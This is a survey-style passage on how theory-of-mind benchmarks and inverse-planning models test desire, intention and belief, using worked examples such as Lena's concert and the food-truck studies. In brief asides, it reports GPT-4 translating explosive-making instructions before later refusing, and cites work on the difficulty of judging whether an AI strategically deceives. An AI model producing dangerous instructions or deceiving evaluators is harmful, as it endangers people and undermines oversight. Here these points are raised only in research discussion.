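A simplified calculation shows how this solves the preference task. Suppose the model starts with a flat prior over how often an agent will choose each of two objects, and the agent then chooses the red one eight times. The probability that it will choose red again is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 90%. If it goes to red, the estimated probability that red is its goal rises from 90% to nearly 100%, a shift of about 0.1. If it goes to blue, that probability falls to nearly zero, a shift of about 0.9. The size of the shift measures surprise. For a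 new agent the estimate starts at 50%, so either choice is equally surprising. If walls surround the red object, the model removes it from the options and gives all the probability to blue, so going to blue is not surprising.

The model treats efficiency in a similar way. It assumes that an agent in state *s* chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × *Q*(*s*, *a*)), where *Q* is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action, and *β* is the agent's efficiency. Suppose the total cost is 5 if the agent starts with a direct step and 7 if it starts with a detour. An agent with *β* = 0 is equally likely to do either, and one with *β* = 2 is about 55 times as likely to take the direct step. An agent that has wandered through eight trials gets a low *β*, so the model assigns very little surprise to another detour. The model also measures how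 improbable the agent's movements are overall, converts all three kinds of surprise into plausibility ratings and multiplies them.

These scores show that a few assumptions about agents are enough to solve BIB, but not how a system could acquire them. The model also worked from a symbolic description of each scene instead of the video. The networks that failed were small and trained only for this purpose, so their scores don't indicate what large models can do.

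### Batteries of questions

Researchers usually test language models on desire with multiple-choice questions. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,860 questions, written from scratch in Chinese and English, that cover 31 abilities from the ATOMS taxonomy. Four of these abilities concern desire: understanding that people want different things, that one person can want several things, that desires affect actions and emotions, and that people sometimes act against a desire they have stated. Only 180 questions test desire, compared with 340 for intention and 882 for belief.

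In more than half of the desire questions, a story character has to persuade another, and the test-taker chooses the best approach. The graduate students who provided the human baseline got only 70% of these right, their lowest score on any of the benchmark's eight tasks. A model's mistakes on these questions may therefore come as much from misjudging an argument as from failing to recognise what somebody wants.

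The CogToM questions by Tong and colleagues include a written version of the broccoli test. Ayaka tastes a carrot, some broccoli and a cookie, likes only the broccoli, and asks for more. In the question, "you" love cookies and dislike broccoli, and the model must choose which food you would hand her. The 22 models averaged about 60%, compared with about 95% on stories in which a character returns to an earlier wish after an interruption.

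Tong and colleagues also arranged six tasks in the order children master them, and found that some models did better on the later ones. Qwen-7B-Chat (2023) scored 5% on the broccoli question and 71% on a later one about hidden emotions. GPT-5.1 (2025) scored 96% on hidden emotions but 62% on an early task about how seeing leads to knowing. The researchers take this as a sign that models use patterns in language to imitate theory of mind instead of developing it as children do.

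The broccoli result only weakly supports that conclusion. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so Qwen-7B-Chat was consistently choosing a wrong answer, presumably the cookies. A toddler who makes this mistake actually wants the crackers, but the model has no taste in food and may have treated the sentence about "your" preferences as a clue to the answer.

The next table sets desire, intention and belief side by side. The ToMBench-Hard scores, for a harder set of questions, come from *Social-R1* (2026).

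| Question set | Test-taker | Desire | Intention | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench (English) | GPT-4-1106 (2023) | 70% | 85% | 83% |
| ToMBench-Hard | GPT-4 (2023) | 52% | 32% | 43% |
| ToMBench-Hard | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 58% | 57% | 46% |
| ToMBench-Hard | o3 (2025) | 58% | 38% | 54% |
| ToMBench-Hard | GPT-5 (2025) | 54% | 26% | 55% |
| ToMBench-Hard | Human participants | 89% | 90% | 84% |

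Newer models do far better on other questions with the same labels, such as CoMMET's text stories, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored at least 90% on all three states. Progress between models probably explains some of the gap, but not why GPT-5 does worse on the hard intention questions than GPT-4, or why DeepSeek-R1 scores more than twice as high as GPT-5. The choice and wording of the questions must also matter a great deal. A "desire score" depends on whether the test asks which snack Sam will pick or how to persuade a reluctant parent to agree to a day out.

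Even scores reported for the same benchmark may not be comparable. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on parts of nine benchmarks. On its 730 ToMBench questions, GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) scored 73.8% and GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 (2023) scored 75.1%. On its CogToM questions, they scored 81.5% and 78.1%. Two years earlier, GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 had averaged 58.7% across the abilities in the full English ToMBench. The model had not changed, so the selection of questions or the procedure must have made the ToMBench test easier.

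Chung and colleagues also merge goals, desires and intentions into one category so that they can compare benchmarks with different labels. A model that recognises what people want but not what they have committed to could therefore get a respectable score in that category. Jev, the best model overall, selects from a fixed list of options and gives a probability for each. Its weakest results were on questions about beliefs and questions that required using a mental state to predict or judge behaviour.

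### Separate scores for separate states

AGENT and BIB vary an agent's preferences but never make it wrong about where anything is, whereas the false-belief task varies Sally's belief and keeps her desire fixed. Tan and colleagues' model explicitly assumes that an agent knows which objects are out of reach. If the agent wrongly thought that a wall still surrounded its favourite object, it would go to the other one, and the model would infer that the agent's preference had changed. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest a benchmark on perceptions and beliefs as the natural extension of BIB.

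The question batteries cover both desire and belief, but in separate questions. In one version of Sally's story, she wants to avoid the sticky marble and wrongly thinks it is in the basket. A system could correctly answer "What does Sally want?" and "Where does she think the marble is?" and still predict that she will go to the basket, because it has not combined the two answers. High average scores on the desire and belief questions would not reveal this failure.

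ToMBench partly addresses the problem with a stricter scoring rule, also used by CoMMET, that gives credit for a story only if all the answers about it are correct. Under this rule, all ten models' scores fell by at least 20 percentage points, and people's fell by 13.6. But answering several separate questions correctly is still different from giving one answer that depends on two mental states. CogToM has five "comprehensive" tasks whose stories involve several abilities at once, such as recognising a flatterer's intention and what the other person believes about it, but each question still tests only one ability.

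## Testing intention as something other than desire

Sally would take the same first step towards the basket whether she had decided to find her marble or merely liked the idea of having it. To measure intention separately from desire, a researcher needs stories in which a character most wants one thing but has committed to another.

### What an intention adds to a desire

Lena wants to go to a concert on Friday and to a friend's dinner that same evening. On Monday she decides on the concert. She still wants both, but now she also intends to go to the concert. Bratman (1987) treats an intention as an element of a partial plan. Lena's plan is partial because it settles where she will be on Friday but not how she will get there. Bridewell's *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* draws on Bratman to explain why such plans are useful. Lena has stored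 the result of her deliberation, so she needn't start again on Tuesday, and she and other people can make further plans around it.

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), expressed commitment in formal logic. In their terms, Lena has a "persistent goal" of being at the concert if three things are true:

1. She believes that she is not at the concert yet.
2. She has chosen to be there later.
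3. She will not give up this choice before she believes either that she has achieved it or that it is impossible.

An intention is, roughly, a persistent goal of carrying out some action. The third condition depends on what Lena believes, so she still intends to go if the band cancels and nobody tells her. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) describe an agent this persistent as "fanatically" committed. The alternative is a commitment that also depends on a reason. Lena might choose the concert because her brother is playing, then hear that he has dropped out. She would still go if she were fanatically committed, but might not if her commitment also depended on that reason.

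Because intentions, unlike desires, have to be consistent, a test could describe Lena, who hopes to go to both events, and Marta, who plans to go to both. It could then ask which of them has made a mistake. The answer is Marta, but only if she knows that the events clash, since the norm in *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) covers only things a person knows to be incompatible. If she thinks the dinner is on Saturday, she has a false belief, but her plans are not irrational.

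An intention also leads a person to look for ways to carry it out. Suppose Lena has committed to going to a concert, but the last bus leaves before it ends. She looks up taxis or asks a friend for a lift. But she would do the same if she had made no commitment and wanted to go to the concert more than she wanted to do anything else that evening. A test item about means therefore measures commitment only if something else has since become more attractive to her than the concert.

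A desire can also be fulfilled by luck, but an intention is fulfilled only if the person carries it out. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, retell an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Tom wants to poison his uncle. Driving to buy the poison, he accidentally kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Tom has what he wanted, but he has not done what he intended. Cheng and colleagues also cite a story task by Schult (2002), in which five- and seven-year-olds understood that people fulfil an intention by carrying out their plan, but three- and four-year-olds did not. A test could use a gentler version of Chisholm's example. Lena plans to buy a ticket, but her sister gives her one first, so she gets what she wanted without doing what she planned.

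### The concert and the dinner

Persistence most directly separates intention from desire. Suppose Lena buys her concert ticket on Monday. On Wednesday she hears that her friend is cooking her favourite dish, and the dinner becomes slightly more appealing than the concert. The test-taker has to say whether she will arrange transport to the concert or accept the dinner invitation. A test-taker that tracks only desire will predict that she accepts the invitation, while one that tracks commitment will predict that she arranges the transport.

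A difference in cost could spoil this item. If Lena can't return the ticket, the concert will cost her nothing more, while going to the dinner still means buying a bottle of wine. A responder could then predict that she will go to the concert by comparing costs and pleasures, without recognizing that she has committed to anything. The story should therefore say that she can get a full refund and that the two evenings cost the same.

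The researcher also needs a comparison story in which Lena has the same ticket but has not decided anything, perhaps because a colleague left it on her desk in case she wanted it. Two other stories vary what she believes about the concert. In all four, the dinner has become slightly more appealing.

| Story | What Lena does | Responder following her strongest desire | Responder following the ticket | Responder following her decision and the real facts |
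|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has decided on the concert | Arranges transport | Wrong | Right | Right |
| She has a ticket but has not decided | Goes to the dinner | Right | Wrong | Right |
| She has decided, but wrongly believes the band has cancelled | Goes to the dinner | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| She has decided, and the band has cancelled, but she has not heard | Arranges transport | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
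| Score | | 50% | 50% | 50% |

To get all four right, a system has to combine Lena's desires, her decision and her beliefs. A system that simply predicts she will give up the concert whenever the story mentions a cancellation would get the first three right and fail only the last. Half of the items should reverse the roles, so that she commits to the dinner and the concert becomes more appealing. Otherwise a system could raise its score by generally favoring one of the two answers.

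The answer to the first story is open to challenge, since Lena could reasonably switch if she now prefers the dinner and can get her money back. Cheng and colleagues tested whether people do switch in such cases. They asked 50 students to steer a hungry character across a grid to either of two equally distant restaurants in as few steps as possible. The students knew that random drift would sometimes push the character off course. In the last trial, the push was not random. As soon as a student moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed the character back, leaving it closer to the other one. Switching was now quicker, and the students earned extra money for efficiency, but 35 of the 50 still carried on to their original restaurant. None of 50 simulated agents did so, because at every step they favoured the route with the most expected reward for the least effort.

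A second experiment put the character at a crossroads, where one path led to a single restaurant and the other kept both within reach without making the route longer. When the crossroads came after four steps, students took the single-restaurant path an estimated 86% of the time, and online participants in a replication took it 64% of the time. The simulated agents had no preference between the paths. When the crossroads came at the start, the online participants took the single-restaurant path only 34% of the time, so they preferred to keep their options open until they had had time to settle on a restaurant.

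These people were making their own choices in a short game, not predicting someone else's, and 15 of the 50 students in the first experiment switched. "Arranges transport" is therefore the more likely answer for Lena, but it isn't certain, and it becomes less likely as the dinner becomes more appealing. If an old friend were flying in for one night, most people would expect her to reconsider. A researcher could avoid fixing a single correct answer by asking for probabilities and comparing them across stories. A system that understands commitment should give the concert a higher probability when Lena has decided to go than when the ticket merely appeared on her desk.

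### How people recognise commitment

A story has to provide evidence of commitment because readers can't see it directly. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, argue that people look for three kinds of evidence: early investments, such as buying a ticket; giving up alternatives; and exposing oneself to criticism, for example by announcing a plan in public. They tested this by leaving the verb out of a sentence and asking students to choose one from options that included desire verbs, such as "want" and "hope", and intention verbs, such as "plan", "intend" and "decide". For a woman who might move to Europe, 84% chose an intention verb when the sentence added that she had already given notice, 41% when it said she would move "next year", and 15% when the move was a childhood dream. In an item close to Lena's case, the speaker doubted that a U2 fan ___ to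 go to the concert, since he hadn't bought tickets yet, and 83% chose an intention verb.

People also use the content of the attitude to tell desire from intention. Lena can want her friend to win a prize, but she can intend only her own actions. When the sentence was about Enja and her husband picking up their daughter from the airport, 85% chose "wanted".

These items would be a poor test of a language model, though easy to give to one. "Given notice" and "plan to move" often occur together in ordinary writing, and predicting missing words is close to what language models learn to do in training. A model could match the students' choices without being able to predict what the woman will do if someone offers her a better job at home. Malle and Knobe's cues are more useful in longer stories that require the test-taker to predict a later action.

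### Unfinished actions

The best-known experiment on understanding intention uses no words at all. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, wanted to know whether 18-month-olds copy what an adult does or what the adult is trying to do. He built five unfamiliar toys, including a dumbbell that came apart and a loop that fitted over a prong. Forty children watched in four groups of ten:

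- One group saw the adult complete each action. These children then did the same in 76% of trials.
- One group saw only failures. The adult's hand slipped off the dumbbell, or the loop dropped beside the prong, three times in a row. These children completed the action in 80% of trials, although they had never seen anyone do it.
- One group saw the adult handle the toys for the same length of time without attempting the action. They produced it in 20% of trials.
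- One group simply received the toys, and produced the action in 24% of trials.

In a second experiment with 60 other children, either a person or a mechanical device with pincers pulled at the dumbbell but slipped off before it came apart. After watching the person, 60% of the children pulled it apart, compared with 10% after watching the device. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age interpret the movements of people, but not of objects, in terms of goals and intentions.

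Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, suggested that the children might have been learning about the toys instead. Seeing a loop fall next to a prong may be enough to suggest that the loop goes on the prong. They repeated the study with 40 infants of about 19 months and added a group that saw each toy before and after the action, while a screen hid the action itself. This group produced the intended action in 48% of trials, compared with 54% after failed attempts, 76% after a full demonstration and 25% after irrelevant handling. After failed attempts, only 32% of the infants' first actions were the intended one, compared with 60% after a full demonstration. That is lower than would be expected if the infants had understood at once what the adult was trying to do.

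These figures are imprecise because each group had only ten infants. The explanation also does not easily account for Meltzoff's finding that few children pulled the dumbbell apart after watching a mechanical device move it in much the same way as the hands did. Neither study establishes how much the infants understood about the adult's mind.

Even on Meltzoff's own reading, the task does not separate intention from desire. A child who works out that the adult wants the dumbbell in two pieces knows enough to finish the job. Meltzoff described the kind of intention he was studying as "something more akin to desires than beliefs". Researchers have still used the task to measure intention. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children* uses a version of it with children with autism. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka (2013), in *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection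 and Intention Prediction*, recreated Meltzoff's experiment for a computer model and defined an intentional action as one performed to reach a desired final state. To test commitment with the same toys, an experimenter could have the adult fail at the dumbbell, notice a more attractive toy, and pause. The child or the AI system would then predict which toy the adult will pick up.

### Intended results and foreseen side effects

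People foresee many results of their actions without intending them. Lena knows that going to the concert will disappoint her friend, but that isn't part of her plan. Cohen and Levesque designed their logic so that an agent can intend something without intending everything it expects to follow.

Tests for young children usually involve accidents instead. In one task in *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, an experimenter flaps the lid of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!", and the child passes by copying only the second action. This distinction is easier because the experimenter's words show which action was intended, and because an accident surprises the person who causes it, whereas Lena can foresee her friend's disappointment.

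Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a definition of intention that separates intended outcomes from foreseen side effects and that researchers can apply to AI agents. Suppose an agent chooses one action over another. It intended a particular outcome if the other action would have been at least as good for it with that outcome guaranteed. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

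The definition also separates intention from desire. Suppose the insurance money is worth 10 to Bob, losing the garage is worth −6, and he dislikes Alice enough for the loss of her car to be worth 1. The fire is then worth 10 − 6 + 1 = 5 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0. If he could have the money without the fire, doing nothing would be worth 10, so he would not set the fire. If Alice were going to lose her car anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 1, so he would still set it. Bob therefore wanted both the money and the loss of Alice's car, but intended only the money. A responder that lists everything Bob would welcome would wrongly include the loss of the car among his intentions.

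Sometimes no single outcome is a sufficient reason. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax bill, and none of these alone would persuade her. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good. This set includes all three of Alice's reasons but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

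An observer rarely knows how much an agent values different outcomes, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. They make the outcome certain and see whether the agent changes what it does. They apply this to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it kept running to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not what it intended. An agent that had trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had the coin. Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4 (2023) to get a user to say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user said the word unprompted, but kept hinting when the user said "apple".

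Ward and colleagues give another example to show that the behavioural version can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the request look more dangerous, but a naive reading of the change would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

Test writers can use the same idea to write questions about a character. They could ask what Bob will do if the insurer refuses to pay, and what he will do if Alice's car survives the fire. He will probably dispute the refusal, but he won't go back to burn the car. These questions are safer than asking whether Bob destroyed the car "intentionally", because Malle and Knobe point out that people distinguish intended from unintended outcomes partly to assign blame, and that this distinction follows different rules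 from people's concept of an intention to act.

### What different evaluations call intention

Kennington (2022) argued in the position paper *Understanding Intention for Machine Theory of Mind* that research on machine theory of mind does not usually focus on intention, in the sense of choice with commitment. This seems to conflict with the list by Ma and colleagues, in which 11 of 21 benchmarks cover intention, though such totals depend on what counts as an intention in each benchmark.

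In NegotiationToM, a benchmark of conversations between people bargaining over camping supplies, an intention is the purpose of an utterance, such as building rapport. MuMA-ToM, which uses video, tests understanding of social goals, such as whether one person in a household is trying to help or hinder another. The table compares these benchmarks with the evaluations above. "Desire alone" means tracking what a person wants and believes, but not what they have committed to.

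| What counts as the intention | Example | Could a system pass by tracking desire alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A destination | The restaurant a player is heading for in the game by Cheng and colleagues | Yes, unless another destination has become the better option |
| The end state of an unfinished action | Meltzoff's dumbbell | Yes |
| The purpose of an utterance | Building rapport in NegotiationToM | Yes, because the purpose is what the speaker wants the remark to achieve |
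| An "I will" statement | "I will go to the concert" | Usually, because people mostly announce what they also want to do |
| A social goal | Helping or hindering in MuMA-ToM | Yes, because it is a desire about how things go for someone else |
| The reason for an action | Bob's fire, from Ward and colleagues | Yes, if the system weighs the desires and does not merely list them |
| A commitment that outlasts a change in desire | Lena's concert | No |

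Malle and Knobe treat "I will" statements as pure expressions of commitment, but these statements can make a test question too easy. If Lena says "I will go to the concert" and the question is what she intends, a system can copy the answer from the text without considering her desires or her commitment. The item becomes informative if she also says that she would rather go to the dinner, and more so if the question is what she does on Friday.

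The definition by Ward and colleagues is the most exact in the table, but it covers why an agent acts as it does now, which they distinguish from intentions for the future. An agent that recalculated its best option at every step, as the simulated players did, could have intentions in their sense and still never stick to a plan. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) comes closer to Bratman's view by defining an AI agent's intentions as the desires it is committed to, each with a priority, a condition for staying in force and a condition for ending. A test writer could specify the same details for Lena, who would keep her plan for the concert through small changes in what she wants but give it up if she believed the band had cancelled.

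Kennington's complaint is therefore more justified than the counts suggest. Most of these evaluations are useful, since an assistant needs to know why a person made a remark or where they are going. But a high score on them is no evidence that a system can tell a wish from a decision. Systems that people already use for writing and design have the same gap. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a survey of research on these systems, found that almost none distinguish a tentative idea from one the user has committed to, and that they act on anything the user communicates. If a user muses that a report might work better as a slideshow, such a system could replace the report.

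## Working out the correct answer when belief and goal are both unknown

The stories about Lena state what she wants, what she has decided and what she has heard, so a reader can work out the right answer from the text. If a test shows only what a character does, the test writer has to infer both the character's goal and belief from that behaviour, which may not be enough to settle either.

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) illustrates the difficulty with Harold, who walks across campus to the library on a Sunday and finds the door locked. The obvious explanation is that he wants a book and wrongly believes that the library is open, but he may be almost certain that it is closed and need the book so badly that he tries anyway. A weak desire for the book could produce the same walk if he strongly believed that the library was open. If he is carrying a book that is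 due back the next day, he may instead know that the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box.

Watching for longer does not entirely remove the difficulty, because any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states, as Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. The problem also arises when the observed agent is an AI system. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that labelling a model's behaviour as strategic deception requires claims about its beliefs and goals, which the evidence may not determine.

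### Inverse planning

Even when several explanations fit, some are more probable than others. Inverse planning is a way to calculate how probable each one is. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) set it out in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, and their 2011 paper extended it to infer beliefs and desires together. The observer goes through four steps:

1. List the possible combinations of goal and belief, and decide how probable each one is before the character does anything.
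2. For each combination, work out how probable the observed action would be if the character were roughly rational. This is the forward model, because it runs from mental states to behaviour.
3. Multiply the two probabilities for each combination.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

Steps 3 and 4 are Bayes' rule. For a single action, the formula is:

P(*g*, *b* | *a*) = P(*a* | *g*, *b*) × P(*g*, *b*) / P(*a*)

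Here *g* is a possible goal, *b* is a possible belief and *a* is the observed action. P(*g*, *b*) is the prior, the probability of that goal and belief before the action. P(*a* | *g*, *b*) is the forward model's probability that a character with that goal and belief would take the action. P(*a*) is the overall probability of the action, the sum of P(*a* | *g*, *b*) × P(*g*, *b*) over every combination of goal and belief. The result, P(*g*, *b* | *a*), is the joint posterior, the probability of that goal and belief together after the observer sees the action.

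"Roughly rational" means that the character usually takes the action with the best expected result, given its beliefs and the effort involved, but sometimes takes a worse one. Baker and colleagues calculate the probability of each action with the same kind of exponential rule that Tan and colleagues use in their model for BIB.

A character's beliefs can change as it moves around and sees things, so a series of actions needs a longer formula. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, use a version of this one:

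P(*g*, *b*₀…*b*ₜ | *s*₁…*s*ₜ, *a*₁…*a*ₜ) ∝ P(*g*) × P(*b*₀) × the product, over every step *i* from 1 to *t*, of P(*b*ᵢ | *b*ᵢ₋₁, *s*ᵢ) × P(*a*ᵢ | *g*, *b*ᵢ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer still has to rescale the results so that they sum to 1. *b*₀ is the character's starting belief, and *s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the scene's state, the character's action and the character's belief at step *i*. P(*b*ᵢ | *b*ᵢ₋₁, *s*ᵢ) is the probability that a character who believed *b*ᵢ₋₁ would believe *b*ᵢ after seeing what is visible at that step. The formula treats the goal as fixed throughout and as independent of the starting belief.

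### The food-truck experiments

Baker and colleagues tested their model on short animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican), but there are only two parking spaces. In one animation, the student leaves his office and can see the Korean truck in the near space, while a building hides the far space. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats at the Korean one.

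He passed the Korean truck, so he was presumably hoping for something better. He wasn't hoping for the Lebanese truck, because he left. The best explanation is that he likes Mexican food most and Lebanese food least, and set out thinking the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. Both the participants and the model drew these conclusions, although no Mexican truck appears in the animation.

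The model tries different values for eating at each truck, from −20 to 100, and subtracts 1 for every step the student takes. It also tries different starting beliefs about whether the far space holds the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. For each combination, it calculates what the student can see from each point, how this changes his beliefs, and which route is then best.

In a 2011 study, sixteen participants from MIT watched 78 animations. On seven-point scales, they rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally thought was in the far space. The correlation between the model's answers and people's average ratings was 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

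Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, report similar figures. The participants and animations match those in the 2011 paper, so this appears to be a fuller analysis of the same data rather than a replication. They added a second experiment, in which 176 online participants used the student's path to infer the locations of three food carts they could not see. The participants knew his order of preference and that either of his top two carts might be closed. Suppose he sees the north cart, walks on to look at the west one, then returns to the north. His favourite must be in the west and closed, because otherwise he would have eaten there or kept looking for it, and the north cart must be his second choice.

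The table compares the full model with three simpler ones. Two leave out part of the forward model. The third has no forward model and uses only cues, such as whether the student is moving towards a given space, which the researchers weighted to fit people's ratings.

| Correlation with people's ratings | Desires | Starting beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
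| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving out beliefs also made the model worse at inferring desires. If the student always knew where everything was, his trip around the building would make no sense as a search for the Mexican truck. Effort also matters, because if walking took none, he could look behind the building out of idle curiosity, and the trip would reveal little about what he expected to find.

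The cue-based model matched people's ratings of beliefs almost as well as the full model did. A system could therefore do well on belief questions about these scenes by using a shortcut such as "he thinks there is something good wherever he is heading". It would do worse on desire questions, which is a reason to ask both.

The evidence for desires is also narrower than a correlation of 0.91 suggests. The animations fall into seven basic types, such as "checks the far space and returns", and people's desire ratings varied little within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual animations barely correlated with people's ratings (0.07). So the model predicts how ratings differ between a few types of path, but there is little evidence that it predicts finer differences.

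### Two containers and two fruits

A smaller example shows the whole calculation. An apple and an orange are in two containers, one near and one far, with one fruit in each. An agent wants one of the fruits and has a belief about which container holds which. All four combinations of goal and belief are equally likely. With probability 0.9, the agent goes to the container it believes holds the fruit it wants. Otherwise it goes to the other one.

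The agent walks to the far container. This action has probability 0.9 for the two combinations in which the agent thinks the fruit it wants is in the far container, and 0.1 for the other two. Multiplying each by the prior of 25% and rescaling gives the third column of the table.

The agent then looks inside, finds the orange and leaves it there. This has probability 0.95 if it wants the apple and 0.05 if it wants the orange. Multiplying by these numbers and rescaling again gives the last column.

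| Goal and starting belief | Before it moves | After it walks to the far container | After it leaves the orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the apple, thinks the apple is far | 25% | 45% | 85.5% |
| Wants the apple, thinks the apple is near | 25% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Wants the orange, thinks the apple is far | 25% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Wants the orange, thinks the apple is near | 25% | 45% | 4.5% |
| **Total: wants the apple** | 50% | 50% | 95% |
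| **Total: thinks the apple is far** | 50% | 50% | 86% |

After the walk, each of the two goals is still 50% likely, and so is each of the two beliefs. The question "What does the agent want?" therefore has no right answer except "either". Asking separately for the probability of each goal and each belief would not distinguish a system that reasoned perfectly from one that ignored the walk, because both would answer 50%.

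The observer has, however, learned how the agent's belief depends on its goal. If the agent wants the apple, it thinks the apple is far with probability 45 / (45 + 5), or 90%. If it wants the orange, that probability is only 10%. A test writer should therefore ask about one state given the other, with a question such as "If the agent wants the apple, where does it think the apple is?" Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) word their belief questions this way in *MMToM-QA*, a benchmark of household videos.

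The second lesson is to use sequences of actions. Once the agent looks inside the far container, it knows where the orange is, so its next action depends only on what it wants. If it leaves the orange, the probability that it wants the apple rises to 95%. An agent that wanted the apple and walked to the far container probably thought the apple was there, so the probability that it started with that false belief rises to 86%. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may reason in this order too, first using the whole path to infer what someone wants and then working back to what that person originally believed.

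The sequence helps only if the observer knows what the agent saw. In a restaurant version of the food-truck task, by Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, an agent approaches a Japanese restaurant, turns back and eats Chinese food. This suggests that it likes Japanese food best if the restaurant was closed, but not if it was open. (Their system, LAIP, and others such as BIP-ALM, by Jin and colleagues, use a language model to estimate how probable each action is. *Who Knows What* (2026) surveys several more systems of this kind.)

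### Writing the answer key

These percentages depend on the prior. Suppose the observer knows from the start that the orange is in the far container, and that the agent probably knows this too, with a correct belief 80% of the time. The walk to the far container is now evidence about the goal, and makes it 74% likely that the agent wants the orange. After the agent leaves the orange behind, the apple is still the better answer at 87%, but the probability that the agent started with a false belief is only 61%. A fair question about the starting belief therefore has to include how the agent formed it, for example that the agent was told where the fruits were by someone who often mixes them up.

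A test writer can avoid guessing at a character's mental states by simulating the character. Doering and colleagues do this with pedestrians who each have set preferences among 24 places and a set belief about which ones are open. The true goal and belief are then known, but they may still be the wrong answer key. If a simulated agent wants the orange and walks to the far container, a good observer should still give each fruit a 50% chance of being the goal. Accepting only "orange" would reward a lucky guess. Doering and colleagues use an inverse-planning model to estimate the best score possible on their task. A test writer could use the same calculation to remove questions that the evidence can't settle.

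Their own system, which learns from examples, also uses a longer record to tell belief from desire. If a pedestrian often used to visit a café but has not been there lately, the system can treat this as evidence that the pedestrian thinks the café has closed. This works because the simulated pedestrians' preferences never change, whereas a real person might have stopped going because they no longer liked the coffee.

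Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, instead derive the answer key from the evaluated system's own predictions. In their stories, a character chooses between a box close by and a basket about 50 steps away, each holding apples, oranges or both. They first had GPT-4o (2024) predict the character's choice for every combination of beliefs, desires and actual contents. From these predictions they calculated which mental states GPT-4o ought to infer from each choice, and found that these often differed from the ones it did infer. This method measures whether a system is consistent, and a consistent system could still have a strange view of how people behave.

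They also used a more lenient rule, which accepts any mental states that would lead GPT-4o to predict the observed choice. A similar rule suits cases with several good explanations. If the agent has only walked to the far container, the rule would accept both "wants the apple and thinks the apple is far" and "wants the orange and thinks the orange is far". But it doesn't account for how probable each explanation is, which is a serious weakness when an action is nearly uninformative. In these stories, a rational character should open the nearby box in 85% of cases, because crossing the room is worthwhile only if the box seems to hold only a fruit the character dislikes. Seeing a character open the box therefore rules out very little, so almost any answer would pass.

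### When the character is not rational

One objection to inverse planning is that people are not always rational. They forget things, take needless detours and choose badly. If the forward model is wrong about how people act, the mental states inferred from it may be wrong too.

Baker and colleagues reply that walking to get food is a simple, familiar activity, in which people may well plan efficiently and expect others to do the same. They add that their model describes how observers reason, so it would still predict observers' judgements correctly if observers assumed that other people were rational in situations where this is false.

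Whether this reply is enough depends on what the answer key is for. If the correct answer is whatever most people would say about a character, the key needs only the assumptions people make. But an assistant that must work out what an actual user wants needs assumptions that are true of that user. The food-truck results support the first use much more than the second, since the student was an animated figure. The results are also weakest where he behaved oddly. In five of the 78 animations, he took a longer route than any belief or desire could justify. Those five produced most of the model's largest errors in 2011, and the 2017 analysis left them out.

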